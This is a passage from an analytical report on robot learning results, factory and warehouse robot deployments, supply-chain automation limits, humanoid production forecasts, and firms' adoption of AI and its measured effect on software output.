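4. The system labels an action as good if it leads to success sooner than that network expected.
5. The robot's model trains on all the attempts with these labels, and engineers then ask it for good actions.

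Adding practice to a robot's training on demonstrations more than doubled the espressos it successfully made per hour and the difficult laundry it successfully folded per hour. Failures on both tasks fell by about half. In a narrower test, after two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up 97 percent of the time. People still had to judge the attempts and put everything back in place between them.

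These success rates depend on generous time limits. The robot had 500 seconds to fold a button-up shirt and ten minutes to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box.

### What the newest systems achieve

Companies have published results for several newer models. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports how quickly the company's latest model learns. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives figures for Google DeepMind's main robot model, and a Google DeepMind model card (2026) covers a smaller version that runs on the robot itself. All the results in the table come from the companies' own tests.

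| Model | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums | 99% |
| GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks, after five minutes of data on each | 83% |
| GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks, after one demonstration of each | 59% |
| π0.7 | Tasks in its training data | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot | 60–80% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
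| Gemini Robotics 2 | Handling a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand | 40% |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Tasks on two robots, with the most training data tested | 53.3% and 75.6% |

Generalist's 99 percent is the most impressive figure, but the company chose the tasks and acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach that rate. The previous model averaged 64 percent on the same tasks. A model without the initial training on human recordings averaged 19 percent, which is good evidence that the recordings help.

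Generalist also shows long runs without human intervention, including one of more than 200 folded boxes and one of 86 T-shirts. A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time would fold 200 boxes in a row only about one time in eight, so either the company filmed a lucky run or the robot is better than 99 percent at this task. The robot folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier models. The timing covers only the folding, so it isn't comparable to a worker's time that includes fetching the cardboard and putting the finished box away.

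GEN-1.5 learns short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, from a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining. Its 59 percent success rate is far too low for a factory, but engineers could use a quick first attempt as the starting point for further training.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on a pair of industrial arms for which they had collected no laundry data. It succeeded in folding shirts 80 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for ten expert teleoperators who were also new to folding shirts with those arms. The model matched people steering an unfamiliar machine from a distance, which is much harder than folding a shirt by hand.

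The gripper and the hand did different tasks, so DeepMind's results don't fairly compare them. According to gmagazine, both used the same trained model, so neither had the advantage of a separately tuned one. But DeepMind says that multi-fingered manipulation "remains challenging" and that its robots need to move faster.

### The disputes over data and touch

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have far less experience to learn from. A hundred thousand years is about 880 million hours, roughly 1,750 times the half a million hours Generalist has collected. If the company's collection doubled every year, it would take almost 11 years to reach 880 million hours.

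However, an hour of reading is hard to compare with an hour of handling objects, and nobody knows how much data a robot needs. City News Service says that training a general model typically takes tens of millions of hours of real robot data, and that only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. That would be a gap of at least 20-fold, much smaller than Goldberg's.

Generalist replies that larger models need less data for each new task. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data, while GEN-1.5 learned simple tasks from five minutes of demonstrations, though less reliably. DeepMind's smaller model shows a similar trend. With the most data tested, it reached 75.6 percent on one robot, compared with 33.3 percent for its predecessor. These results suggest that the gap may matter less than its size implies, but they don't show that the same method will reach 99 percent on long or difficult jobs.

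Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so that they can collect data as they work. Some firms already do this. When a robot from the start-up Ultra gets stuck packing an order, a person steps in remotely, and the correction becomes training data.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that collecting more videos won't teach today's humanoid robots human dexterity, because videos and most robot recordings contain almost no information about touch. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which detect pressure, vibration and slipping.

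But many tasks don't require human dexterity. The robot in *π*0.6* relied on three cameras and the positions of its joints and two-fingered grippers. It still ground coffee, pressed it down, locked the holder into an espresso machine and served the drink in more than 90 percent of attempts. People with numb fingertips are clumsy, but they can still pick things up by watching their hands. Binder adds that people with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no feeling, can farm and weld.

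In 2025 Benjie Holson, who had spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots project, published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of tasks he thought were beyond current robots. They included making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed most of them using cameras and simple grippers, after giving its model extra training on the tasks. By April 2026, its π0.7 model could do several without that extra training. Holson has since published a harder set that robots have yet to complete.

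Brooks's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about humanlike hands than as a case against automation. DeepMind has had trouble with five-fingered hands, and Generalist says teleoperators work slowly partly because they can't feel the forces on the robot. Both support Brooks. Touch matters most where a camera can't see, as when an electrician connects a plug behind a panel. A factory can redesign some of these jobs so that a gripper can do them, but a repair worker has to work with what is already installed.

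### Robots at work in factories and warehouses

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, uses humanoid Kuavo robots from Leju Robotics to load parts. Fifteen robots work at 15 stations and handle more than ten types of part. They could not grip the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. A robot now takes 35 to 40 seconds per part, and City News Service reports a success rate above 98 percent.

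| Over an eight-hour shift | Skilled worker | Kuavo robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time per part | About 15 seconds | 35–40 seconds |
| Parts attempted | 1,920 | 720–823 |
| Failures at a 98% success rate | Not reported | About 15 |

Fifteen failures a shift is roughly one every half hour. The true number should be lower, since the success rate is above 98 percent. But if each robot did fail 15 times a shift, 15 robots would fail about 225 times. If each failure took someone two minutes to fix, the repairs would take seven and a half hours, almost a full shift for one person. At 40 percent of human speed, the 15 robots do the work of six people, so after subtracting the person fixing them, the factory would save the labour of about five.

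ZhaoFeng's annual totals are less impressive than its cycle times. The robots handled a little over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, or about one a minute. Spread over 15 robots, that is about 67 hours each, less than two working weeks in a year. If each robot had instead run for 1,000 hours, it would have handled only about four parts an hour.

A fixed robot arm can do a similar job in as little as ten seconds, and ZhaoFeng hopes to cut the humanoids' time to 15 seconds. The humanoids make more sense for small and medium-sized firms that often switch products, because a conventional arm can't easily adapt after a tool change. The analyst doesn't expect the humanoids to do difficult car-making work, such as assembling wiring, for at least another eight years.

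Two of Physical Intelligence's customers provide better evidence about how much human help robots need. In accounts published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra reports that a robot packed online orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. The robotics company Weave used the same AI model to fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) puts the laundry robot's autonomy at 92 percent and Ultra's packing speed at 165 items an hour.

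If both percentages refer to time, a person would have to help the packing robot for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift and the laundry robot for about 38. One remote worker could in theory look after 27 packing robots or 12 laundry robots, but fewer in practice because several robots may need help at once. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's initial training halved the number of interventions, so the need for human help may fall quickly as robots collect more data.

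Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in over 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina. That is about 72 parts an hour by the company's own count. In a more recent BMW trial, a Figure robot moves components from containers into trolleys. Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, said the robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. His admission is more credible than praise would be, because BMW wants the trial to succeed.

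Agility Robotics says its two-legged robot, Digit, had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic containers) at a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025, after about a year and a half of commercial work. That is about 300 totes per working day, which a person moving one a minute would finish in five hours. The total is evidence of continued use, but judging productivity would require knowing how many robots there were and how many hours they ran.

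Some experts doubt that factories need humanoids. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. If wheels or a fixed base work as well as legs, slow progress in humanoids won't necessarily hold back automation.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

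A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours. If it works around the clock at human speed, that takes six weeks. The general formula is

hours to pay back = upfront cost / (hourly wage × relative speed − upkeep − supervision)

where a relative speed of 1 means the robot works as fast as a person. The table applies this formula with some illustrative costs. Upkeep is $1 an hour. One person paid $30 an hour supervises 15 robots, which adds $2 an hour for each. Integration, meaning the work of fitting the robot into a production line, costs $60,000. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

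| | Upfront cost | Saving per hour | Time to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, around the clock | $30,000 | $30 | 6 weeks |
| 40 percent of human speed | $30,000 | $12 | 15 weeks |
| Upkeep and supervision | $30,000 | $9 | 20 weeks |
| Integration | $90,000 | $9 | 14 months |
| One eight-hour shift, five days a week | $90,000 | $9 | Nearly 5 years |

Many firms would still find a robot an attractive investment if it paid for itself in fourteen months, but not if it took five years and the robot wore out or a much better model appeared before then. A factory that runs only one shift a day therefore has far less reason to buy one.

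The number of robots each person can supervise matters even more. If one person could supervise only four, the payback time for a robot working around the clock would rise from 14 months to almost three years. With only two per supervisor, each robot would cost more to run than it saved. If the robots worked at human speed, with 15 per supervisor, the payback time would fall to 20 weeks.

Payback also depends heavily on wages. If labour cost $8 an hour, which is closer to pay in many developing countries, payback would take about six years even with round-the-clock work. All these calculations leave out the cost of the AI model and of damaged goods. They also assume that the rest of the production line can run at the pace of a slow robot. If it can't, the factory needs two or three robots to replace one person.

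Slow robots would also lower Binder's growth estimates. At 40 percent of human speed, each robot would replace fewer than two workers instead of the four he assumes. In his model, this would slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it. Unreliable robots would be a bigger problem for his estimates, because he assumes no people are available to help when robots fail.

### One tuned task or a general skill

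A robot that successfully folds boxes 99 percent of the time may be unable to pack them. The model π0.7 has shown some ability to do unfamiliar tasks. It followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen, and did much better than earlier models. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of its training data, it did worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth, so variety helped the model independently of the amount of data.

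It still can't work out a long new task from a simple request. To cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it needed a person to tell it each step, such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. The researchers could then use these instructions to train a second model to guide the robot instead. In one early air-fryer experiment, half an hour of rewording the instructions raised the success rate from 5 to 95 percent, researcher Lucy Shi says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The improvement is encouraging, but it also shows how much a published success rate can depend on preparation.

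Ai and colleagues admit they can't be certain which tasks are new to the model, because their data contain so many scenes that a similar action may appear under another name.

Tests by outsiders have produced much lower scores, though on older models. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran about 300 trials of a version of π0, an ancestor of π0.7, in their own laboratory. On average, it got a little over 40 percent of the way through a task. In that year's BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest of 50 simulated household tasks, the winning team scored about 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. Neither result measures the 2026 models, but both are reasons to be cautious about expecting a company's success rates to hold in someone else's building.

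A test would give better evidence of general skill if outsiders chose the workplaces and tasks after the company had finished training its model. Every robot would get the same short preparation, perhaps an hour of demonstrations. The testers would publish every attempt, with the time it took and the minutes of human help, and compare the results with those of a temporary worker given the same preparation. A 95 percent success rate on 100 such tasks, at half the worker's speed, would be stronger evidence of general skill than a 99.9 percent success rate at handling one kind of box.

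Testing a robot's reliability is slow. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than 1 percent of the time, testers need about 300 attempts without a failure. For a failure rate below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000. If each attempt takes five minutes, that is 250 hours of work for one robot, and testers would have to repeat the process for every task. A company can test an AI agent overnight by running it on thousands of computers, but it would need thousands of robots to test a robot as quickly.

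## How much of an industrial supply chain could run without people

Even a robot that never failed would depend on the people who help mine its copper, build the factory that makes its chips and thread the cables through its joints. A factory robot arm is a useful product to trace through the supply chain, because an industrial explosion would need robots to make more robots. The arm has a cast metal body, motors with copper windings and magnets, gears, cables, and a controller containing chips.

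### From the mine to the finished arm

The copper might come from Gabriela Mistral, a mine in northern Chile where driverless Komatsu trucks have hauled the ore since 2008. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trains that each carry about 28,000 tonnes of iron ore to the coast, while staff in Perth supervise them from about 1,500 kilometres away. People at such mines still load explosives into the blast holes, change tyres and repair the trucks.

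Smelting and rolling metal are among the easier steps to automate, because the material moves through fixed equipment and sensors can track its temperature and shape. At a Voestalpine mill in Donawitz, Austria, 14 people run a line that can make 500,000 tonnes of steel wire a year. A mill of that size from the 1960s needed as many as 1,000. The 14 don't include support staff, such as those who handle shipping.

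For parts and assembly, the best-known example is Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker. Its robots have been building other robots since 2001, in a factory that can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. This is the closest robots have come to reproducing themselves, but Fanuc still needs people to service the machines and plan the work.

In a large chip factory, vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers from one machine to the next, so people rarely touch the product. But people still install and maintain the machines. ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuits on the wafers, needs about 250 engineers and six months to install its newest model.

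Moving goods around a building is now fairly easy to automate, and Amazon alone operates over a million mobile robots in its warehouses. But people still load most lorries and crew the ships.

A supply chain that ran without people would also need machines to build its factories. At Naruse Dam in northern Japan, a few people in a control room have supervised up to 14 driverless bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks for the construction company Kajima. A dam suits this method because the machines repeat the same few operations over a large open site. Fitting pipes, wiring and equipment inside a building is still manual work almost everywhere. Repair is even less automated, and no large site has machines that do most of its maintenance.

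These sites are among the most automated in the world, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. At nearly all of them, the company automated the steady flow of material and kept people for installation, breakdowns and anything unusual.

### How much of the work needs a body

In the fifth part of his series, Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how much of this work is physical. He listed the occupations needed in his input-output model's self-reproducing economy, used O*NET to break each into detailed activities, and weighted each activity by the number of people who do it. He then sorted the activities by what it would take to automate them.

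| Work | Share of labour | What could replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary without human workers, or possible remotely | About 53% | Nothing, or an AI agent |
| Operating a vehicle, crane or similar machine | 6% | Sensors and AI control on the same machine |
| Inspecting, measuring and reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Manual work in factories | About 16.5% | Robot arms and grippers |
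| Manual work in the field | About 10.5% | Rugged mobile machines with arms |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Robots with somewhat humanlike bodies |

The last three rows add up to the 33 percent of work that needs movement and dexterity. Binder assigns 50 percent of that work to factories, 32 percent to field jobs and 18 percent to installation and repair.

The figure in the first row is much higher than Epoch AI's estimate that 34 percent of all tasks are remote, partly because it includes work that would not be needed without human workers. Much of the remaining work is routine paperwork, data collection and coordination. Binder assumes an AI that can do any remote job, so his 53 percent is not an estimate of what today's agents could take over.

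The percentages are less exact than they look. O*NET describes what people do, so Binder had to judge whether each activity would still be necessary and what kind of machine could do it. He calls the split of manual work approximate, because factory workers make some repairs and mechanics do some routine servicing. For construction, he says a rigorous method would grade every task from already demonstrated to truly hard, and that he hasn't done this. He calls it a guess that an AGI with today's hardware would fail at only a few percent of tasks.

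### Why cables and blind repairs resist

Binder expects factory work to be the easiest of the three groups of manual work to automate, because engineers can redesign the building, the machines and the flow of parts. Planning a robot arm's motions in advance can cost several times the price of the arm today. An AI that could work out the motions and handle exceptions would remove most of that cost.

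Field work is harder because the ground, the weather and the task keep changing. But Binder points out that the heavy part of construction is coarse work with large pieces, and that cranes and excavators already supply the force. He imagines a boom lift with robot arms in place of the workers' basket. He argues that nobody sells such a machine because, until now, no AI has been able to run it.

Repair is the hardest group to automate, because breakdowns are out of the ordinary and a mechanic has to work around whatever is already there.

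Some factory work is also hard to automate, such as assembling wire harnesses, the bundles of cables that carry power and signals through a car or a robot. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires, but none can route a whole harness. Cables bend in ways that are hard to predict, nearly every design is different, and labour has usually cost less than special machinery. Laboratory robots are only starting to press single wires into clamps.

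Binder thinks automation could lag longest in work mechanics do by feel, such as plugging in a connector hidden behind a flange, because today's grippers have almost no sense of touch.

He suggests avoiding the problem where possible. A factory can assemble and test an entire power room before a crane lowers it into place. A repair robot can pull out a whole failed module and leave the delicate work to be done at a bench elsewhere, as airlines and data centres already do. Connectors can have pins that guide them into position.

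These are good answers for new plants, but they do much less for the existing mines and power stations that the first rounds of an industrial explosion would depend on. Binder's evidence about robot bodies is also thin for heavy repairs. He reasons, fairly, that if a remote operator can make a robot do a task, its body must be capable of it. But the demonstrations he cites are mostly light household chores, and he acknowledges that none include digging or power tools.

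### How many robots there are

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The stock grew by 9 percent, and at that rate it would double in about eight years. Roughly three in ten of the new robots replaced old ones going out of use. China installed 59 percent of the new robots, and the United States, in second place, installed about 6 percent.

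The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, growth of about 7.5 percent a year. A few large buyers could change that forecast. According to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), Toyota thinks it may need around 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be conventional machines and the company has not approved a budget.

For robots outside factories, Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026) gives the federation's count of almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, nearly half of which move goods. The count covers 238 suppliers and includes no estimate for the rest of the industry, so the true total is higher.

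Humanoids are still a small addition. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Broader counts for that year are 16,000 in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and over 18,000 from the market research firm IDC (2026).

Sales have since grown very quickly, though nobody has an exact figure. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide counts of 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* gives IDC's figure as about 25,000, at an average price of $29,600. That price is nearly the $30,000 in Binder's model, but few of these machines can do the work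 of one person, let alone the four he assumes.

Most humanoid robots don't work in factories. More than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*. A Taiwanese summary of the same data, 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強*, puts guiding visitors and similar services at about 19 percent, manufacturing at 13 percent and warehousing at 5 percent. That is around 4,000 humanoids for factories and warehouses in six months, while factories were installing conventional robots at a rate of more than 300,000 every six months.

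WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) includes a rival estimate from Smart Analytics Global that "industrial and commercial" uses made up more than 70 percent. The two estimates may be compatible if robots that greet customers or perform at shopping centres count as commercial.

Other evidence suggests that humanoids do little factory work so far. Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that carmakers have only single- or double-digit numbers of them in their plants. Chinese state-backed "robot schools" buy many humanoids to collect training data. Global humanoid shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, but most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年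 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) that use in factories and warehouses is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

### How fast humanoid production could grow

Demand for humanoid robots would be much higher if they could do most manual jobs. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots industry could then produce. They assume that demand becomes practically unlimited at the end of 2027, that people still run the factories, and that robots don't yet help much in building more robots.

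They put little trust in the present trend in humanoid robot output, because it starts from very small numbers and most buyers so far want the robots for research or marketing. Output has been doubling every six months, and would reach about 75 million a year in 2031 if that continued.

The first method is based on past emergencies. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A similar acceleration would bring humanoid robot production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

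The second method, which adds up the factories and parts, gives a lower estimate than the first. Building a factory takes six to nine months in China if money isn't a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take under a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, which is not many for an industry of that size.

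The supply of parts is a tighter limit. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gear sets that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The table shows how many humanoids could be built with the world's current output of each part if no other industry used any.

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads | 500,000 |
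| Cycloidal reducers, often for elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors and precise position encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2,500,000 |
| Servo motors | About 4,500,000 |

Other industries also use reducers, for example in conventional robot arms, so the real limit today is well below 500,000. The table is also based on a robot with fairly simple hands, and Denain and Rivière say that copying the hands of Tesla's Optimus could require three or more times as many reducers. However, making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking, and Chinese manufacturers are expanding quickly.

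Denain and Rivière conclude that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable after such a jump in demand. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. IDC forecasts only 750,000 for 2030, so weak demand may limit production before a shortage of gears does.

Even the larger numbers are small next to the world's workforce of about 3.5 billion. If each humanoid replaced four full-time workers, 10 million humanoids would add the equivalent of 40 million workers, or a little over 1 percent of the workforce. If they worked at 40 percent of human speed, they would add less than half a percent. Humanoid production would have to keep doubling for several years after 2030 before it could replace most physical labour, unless other kinds of robot did much of the work.

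The risk to robots' magnet supply comes more from politics than from a lack of manufacturing skill. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* estimates that actuators, the units that move each joint, account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Actuator motors usually contain rare-earth magnets. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of magnet capacity at 90 percent, compared with 40 percent for precision bearings. After China restricted rare-earth exports in April 2025, Ford had to close a car plant in Chicago for a week. Engineers can design motors without these magnets, but those motors are usually heavier for the same force, a serious drawback in an arm or leg.

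McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that actuators as a whole also depend on one of the least developed groups of suppliers, whereas batteries and computers can draw on the electric car and electronics industries.

### Chips, memory and power

Robots compete with AI agents for computing. As a rough estimate based on Binder's cost assumptions, ten million humanoids doing the work of 40 million people would need about $130 billion worth of data centres, at $425,000 for every 130 workers. The robots would cost $300 billion. The computing figure is much less certain than the price of the robots.

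TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips and depends on ASML for its most advanced lithography machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that these chips use. This memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as the ordinary memory used in robot controllers, phones and cars. New chip and memory factories take years to build and equip, so a boom in virtual labour could make robots more expensive just as AI was getting good enough to control them.

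Electricity is more likely to run short at particular sites than worldwide. If each $425,000 share of a data centre drew 10 kilowatts, about as much as a server with eight AI chips, those 10 million humanoids would need around 3 gigawatts of computing. At half a kilowatt each, their bodies would use another 5 gigawatts while working. The total is about 0.2% of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts that the world generates on average. But a data centre or factory needs its power in one place, and buyers of large transformers and gas turbines often wait years for delivery.

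### When people do the last 5 percent

Suppose machines did 95 percent of the work in the robot arm's supply chain and people did the rest, mostly repairs. If a production line has 20 machines in a row and each breaks down once every 1,000 hours, the line stops about every 50 hours and can't restart without a mechanic. Spare machines would only delay the shutdown. Out of a thousand machines with the same failure rate, half would be broken within about a month.

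Such a chain also could not reproduce itself, because a second set of mines and factories would need a second set of repair crews. As with Binder's one task in 20, it could still grow a lot before it ran out of people. If automation cut the labour needed in construction to a tenth, the industry could double in size every year for a little over three years before it needed more builders than it has today.

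Training is a more immediate difficulty than the total number of people. If the number of machines doubled every year and each needed as much repair as before, the economy would need eight times as many mechanics and electricians after three years, but an American electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years.

The AI-directed workers that Forethought imagines could fill part of this gap. Much of the work in a repair is finding out what is wrong, which an AI could do from sensor readings and the worker's camera. If a four-hour repair involved three hours of diagnosis and one hour of replacing a part, AI diagnosis would let one mechanic do four times as many repairs.

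An AI's instructions could not give a beginner the manual skill that comes with practice, and a mistake with a high-voltage cable can kill. It would make sense for experienced mechanics to do the dangerous and awkward jobs while former office workers swapped modules and plugged in connectors. The former office workers would have to live near the machines, though, and many mines and power stations are far from the offices where AI would first replace people.

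## How fast firms adopt AI and robots, and what shows in output and jobs

AI would probably replace office workers first, but most American firms were not using it in the spring of 2026. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), based on a regular survey of businesses, reports that the share of firms using AI was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026.

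These figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. Until November 2025 the survey asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI "in any business function", so a plumbing firm that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts as a user. The new wording almost doubled the reported share, according to TechInformed, so a chart that joins the two series shows a false jump in adoption. Adoption was already rising quickly under the old wording, by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

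The survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that use would grow by more than 25 percent, but it grew by only 14 percent. Their forecasts have since become more accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption had reached that level by the end of June. Firms now expect the share to rise by about three percentage points every six months. At that pace, half of them would be using AI in about five years.

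Large firms are well ahead in using AI. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 percent used it. Use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but not noticeably among smaller ones. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the share of firms using AI at 39.7 percent in the information sector and around 14 percent in retail.

Among European firms with ten or more employees, 20 percent used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share was 13.5 percent in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), so more than half of the rise came in the final year. In 2025, the share was 42 percent in Denmark and 5.2 percent in Romania. The stock of factory robots is growing more slowly than AI use.

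### From trying AI to handing over work

A firm that counts as a user may be doing very little with AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. Firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers. But Allen cites a separate survey in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work, so some people probably use it at firms that report no use.

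Regular use doesn't necessarily save much time either. IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究：AI 最先冲击年轻劳动者* describes a study of 25,000 workers in Denmark, 64 percent of whom used AI. The AI users saved an average of 2.8 percent of their working time, about an hour in a 37-hour week. The researchers found no measurable change in pay or hours.

Firms that hand whole tasks to AI are easiest to find in software. At one company that researchers followed for more than two years, AI wrote about 90 percent of the code changes by April 2026. At Anthropic, agents worked six times as many hours as the staff by August, according to its own assessment. But AI can write a lot of code without raising output much. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised programmers' output by 3.6 percent.

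### Where the extra code went

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds the changes to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

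They measured how much each developer's output changed after that person first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They couldn't just compare AI users with non-users, because the early adopters were already much more productive.

Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After removing changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. Two stricter statistical methods give average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods miss part of an effect that grows over time.

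The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Size alone is weak evidence because AI tends to write longer code, but the number of pull requests that added new features also roughly doubled. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The extra code overloaded the reviewers. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewed 84 percent. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but reversals only reflect the mistakes they noticed.

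Merged code still has to be turned into a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to see how much of the extra work reached users. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Current developers who appear not to use AI would have been an unreliable comparison, because many of them may use it privately.

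The table shows the rounded percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
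| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

The paper's main comparison is between a 180 percent increase in commits and a 30 percent increase in releases. Both figures add up effects on different groups of adopters, so neither describes any one group. The releases figure also leaves out agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits rise 145 percent, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

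This pattern fits the weak-link formula. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human work at the next stage, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. They estimate that code has a weight of 75 percent at that next stage. With those values, an unlimited supply of code would increase the number of files changed by only 59 percent.

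Autocomplete increased it by 51 percent, so it was already near that limit. Agents working alongside developers increased it by 187 percent, which suggests they had also taken over some of the later work. The exact values are uncertain because the estimates come from fitting a curve to only five points, but the comparison shows how a weak link can move as AI improves.

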